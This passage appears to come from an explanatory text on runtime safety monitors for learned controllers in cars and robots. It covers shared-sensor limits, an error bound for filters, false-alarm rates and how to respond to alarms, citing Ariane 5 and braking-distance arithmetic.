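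Many learned controllers also process the camera images themselves. If the filter gets its obstacle distances from the same network, replacing that network also changes the estimated range of states, so the proof no longer covers the replacement.

### Monitors that share a sensor or model

A filter that uses the controller's own list of obstacles can stop the car from hitting anything on the list. If the list omits a pedestrian, the filter calculates no margin for that person and lets the car continue. For this reason, *TRIM* (2026) calls missed objects silent failures. Its monitor checks the detector's internal values over several lidar frames for signs of a miss, which worked better than checking a single frame. Such a monitor can catch misses that leave a trace in those values, but it has no separate source of data about the road.

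Sharing a model causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues warn in their review that if one network both proposes an action and predicts whether it is safe, the same prediction error can affect both the proposal and the safety prediction. A separate calculation using the same camera can still catch some faults in the network, such as a command to accelerate towards an obstacle that both have detected, but it can't detect an obstacle hidden by dirt on the lens.

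Wan and colleagues show that no filter can avoid this limit by using cleverer software. Suppose 20 m/s is safe on a dry road but not on ice. Let α be the probability that the filter allows that speed on ice, and β the probability that it refuses it on a dry road. Let δ measure how well the available measurements distinguish the two roads, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

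If the camera images are identical, δ is 0, and a filter that allows 20 m/s on 95 percent of dry roads also allows it on at least 95 percent of icy ones. If adding a thermometer raises δ to 0.6, that minimum falls to 35 percent. Without better measurements, the company can limit the car to speeds that are safe on both dry and icy roads, keep it off the road in freezing weather, or have it switch to a fallback that works on ice.

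### What should happen after an alarm?

Most alarms may be false, even with a good monitor. Suppose a serious problem occurs in one run out of 1,000, and a monitor performs as well as the one on the humanoid robot. In 1,000 runs, it would raise about 67 false alarms and have an 89 percent chance of detecting the one real problem. The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe even when nothing is wrong, which rules out a sudden stop on a motorway.

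| Response | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or shut down | A healthy backup can take over, or the machine is safe when it stops | The machine loses a function it still needs |
| Degraded operation | Lower speed or a smaller operating domain restores the margin | The margin is still too small |
| Best-effort output | The machine can't stop safely and has no healthy backup | Other parts of the system treat a poor estimate as a good one |

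Shutting down a faulty channel makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup probably doesn't have the same fault. The timing of the alarms can show whether the faults are random. If each of two channels has one random fault per 10,000 hours, the probability that the second fails within a tenth of a second of the first is about one in 360 million. Two alarms that close together almost certainly have a common cause. Shutting down both channels, as happened on Ariane 5, then loses the function and leaves the cause in place. If a machine can't stop, it is safer to shut down a channel only while another is healthy.

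Stopping a machine isn't always simple, even on the ground. A humanoid robot that cuts its motors mid-stride falls over. Munn and colleagues gave their robot a choice of prepared responses, including a safe stop, a controlled fall and a recovery movement.

Degraded operation works well when engineers know which margin has shrunk. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that slows from 20 to 10 m/s can stop within the same 29 m with a quarter of the grip, a friction coefficient of 0.175 instead of 0.7. It can therefore stop within that distance on packed snow, at 0.35, but not on ice, at 0.05. Engineers can also restore an earlier software version after a faulty update, but this can't restore grip or repair a brake.

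The last resort is for the channel to keep sending its best estimate, which the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended for sensors. If the channel also warns that the estimate may be wrong, the receiving computer can make smaller corrections or rely more on other sensors. Engineers have to design and test the receiving software to respond to that warning.
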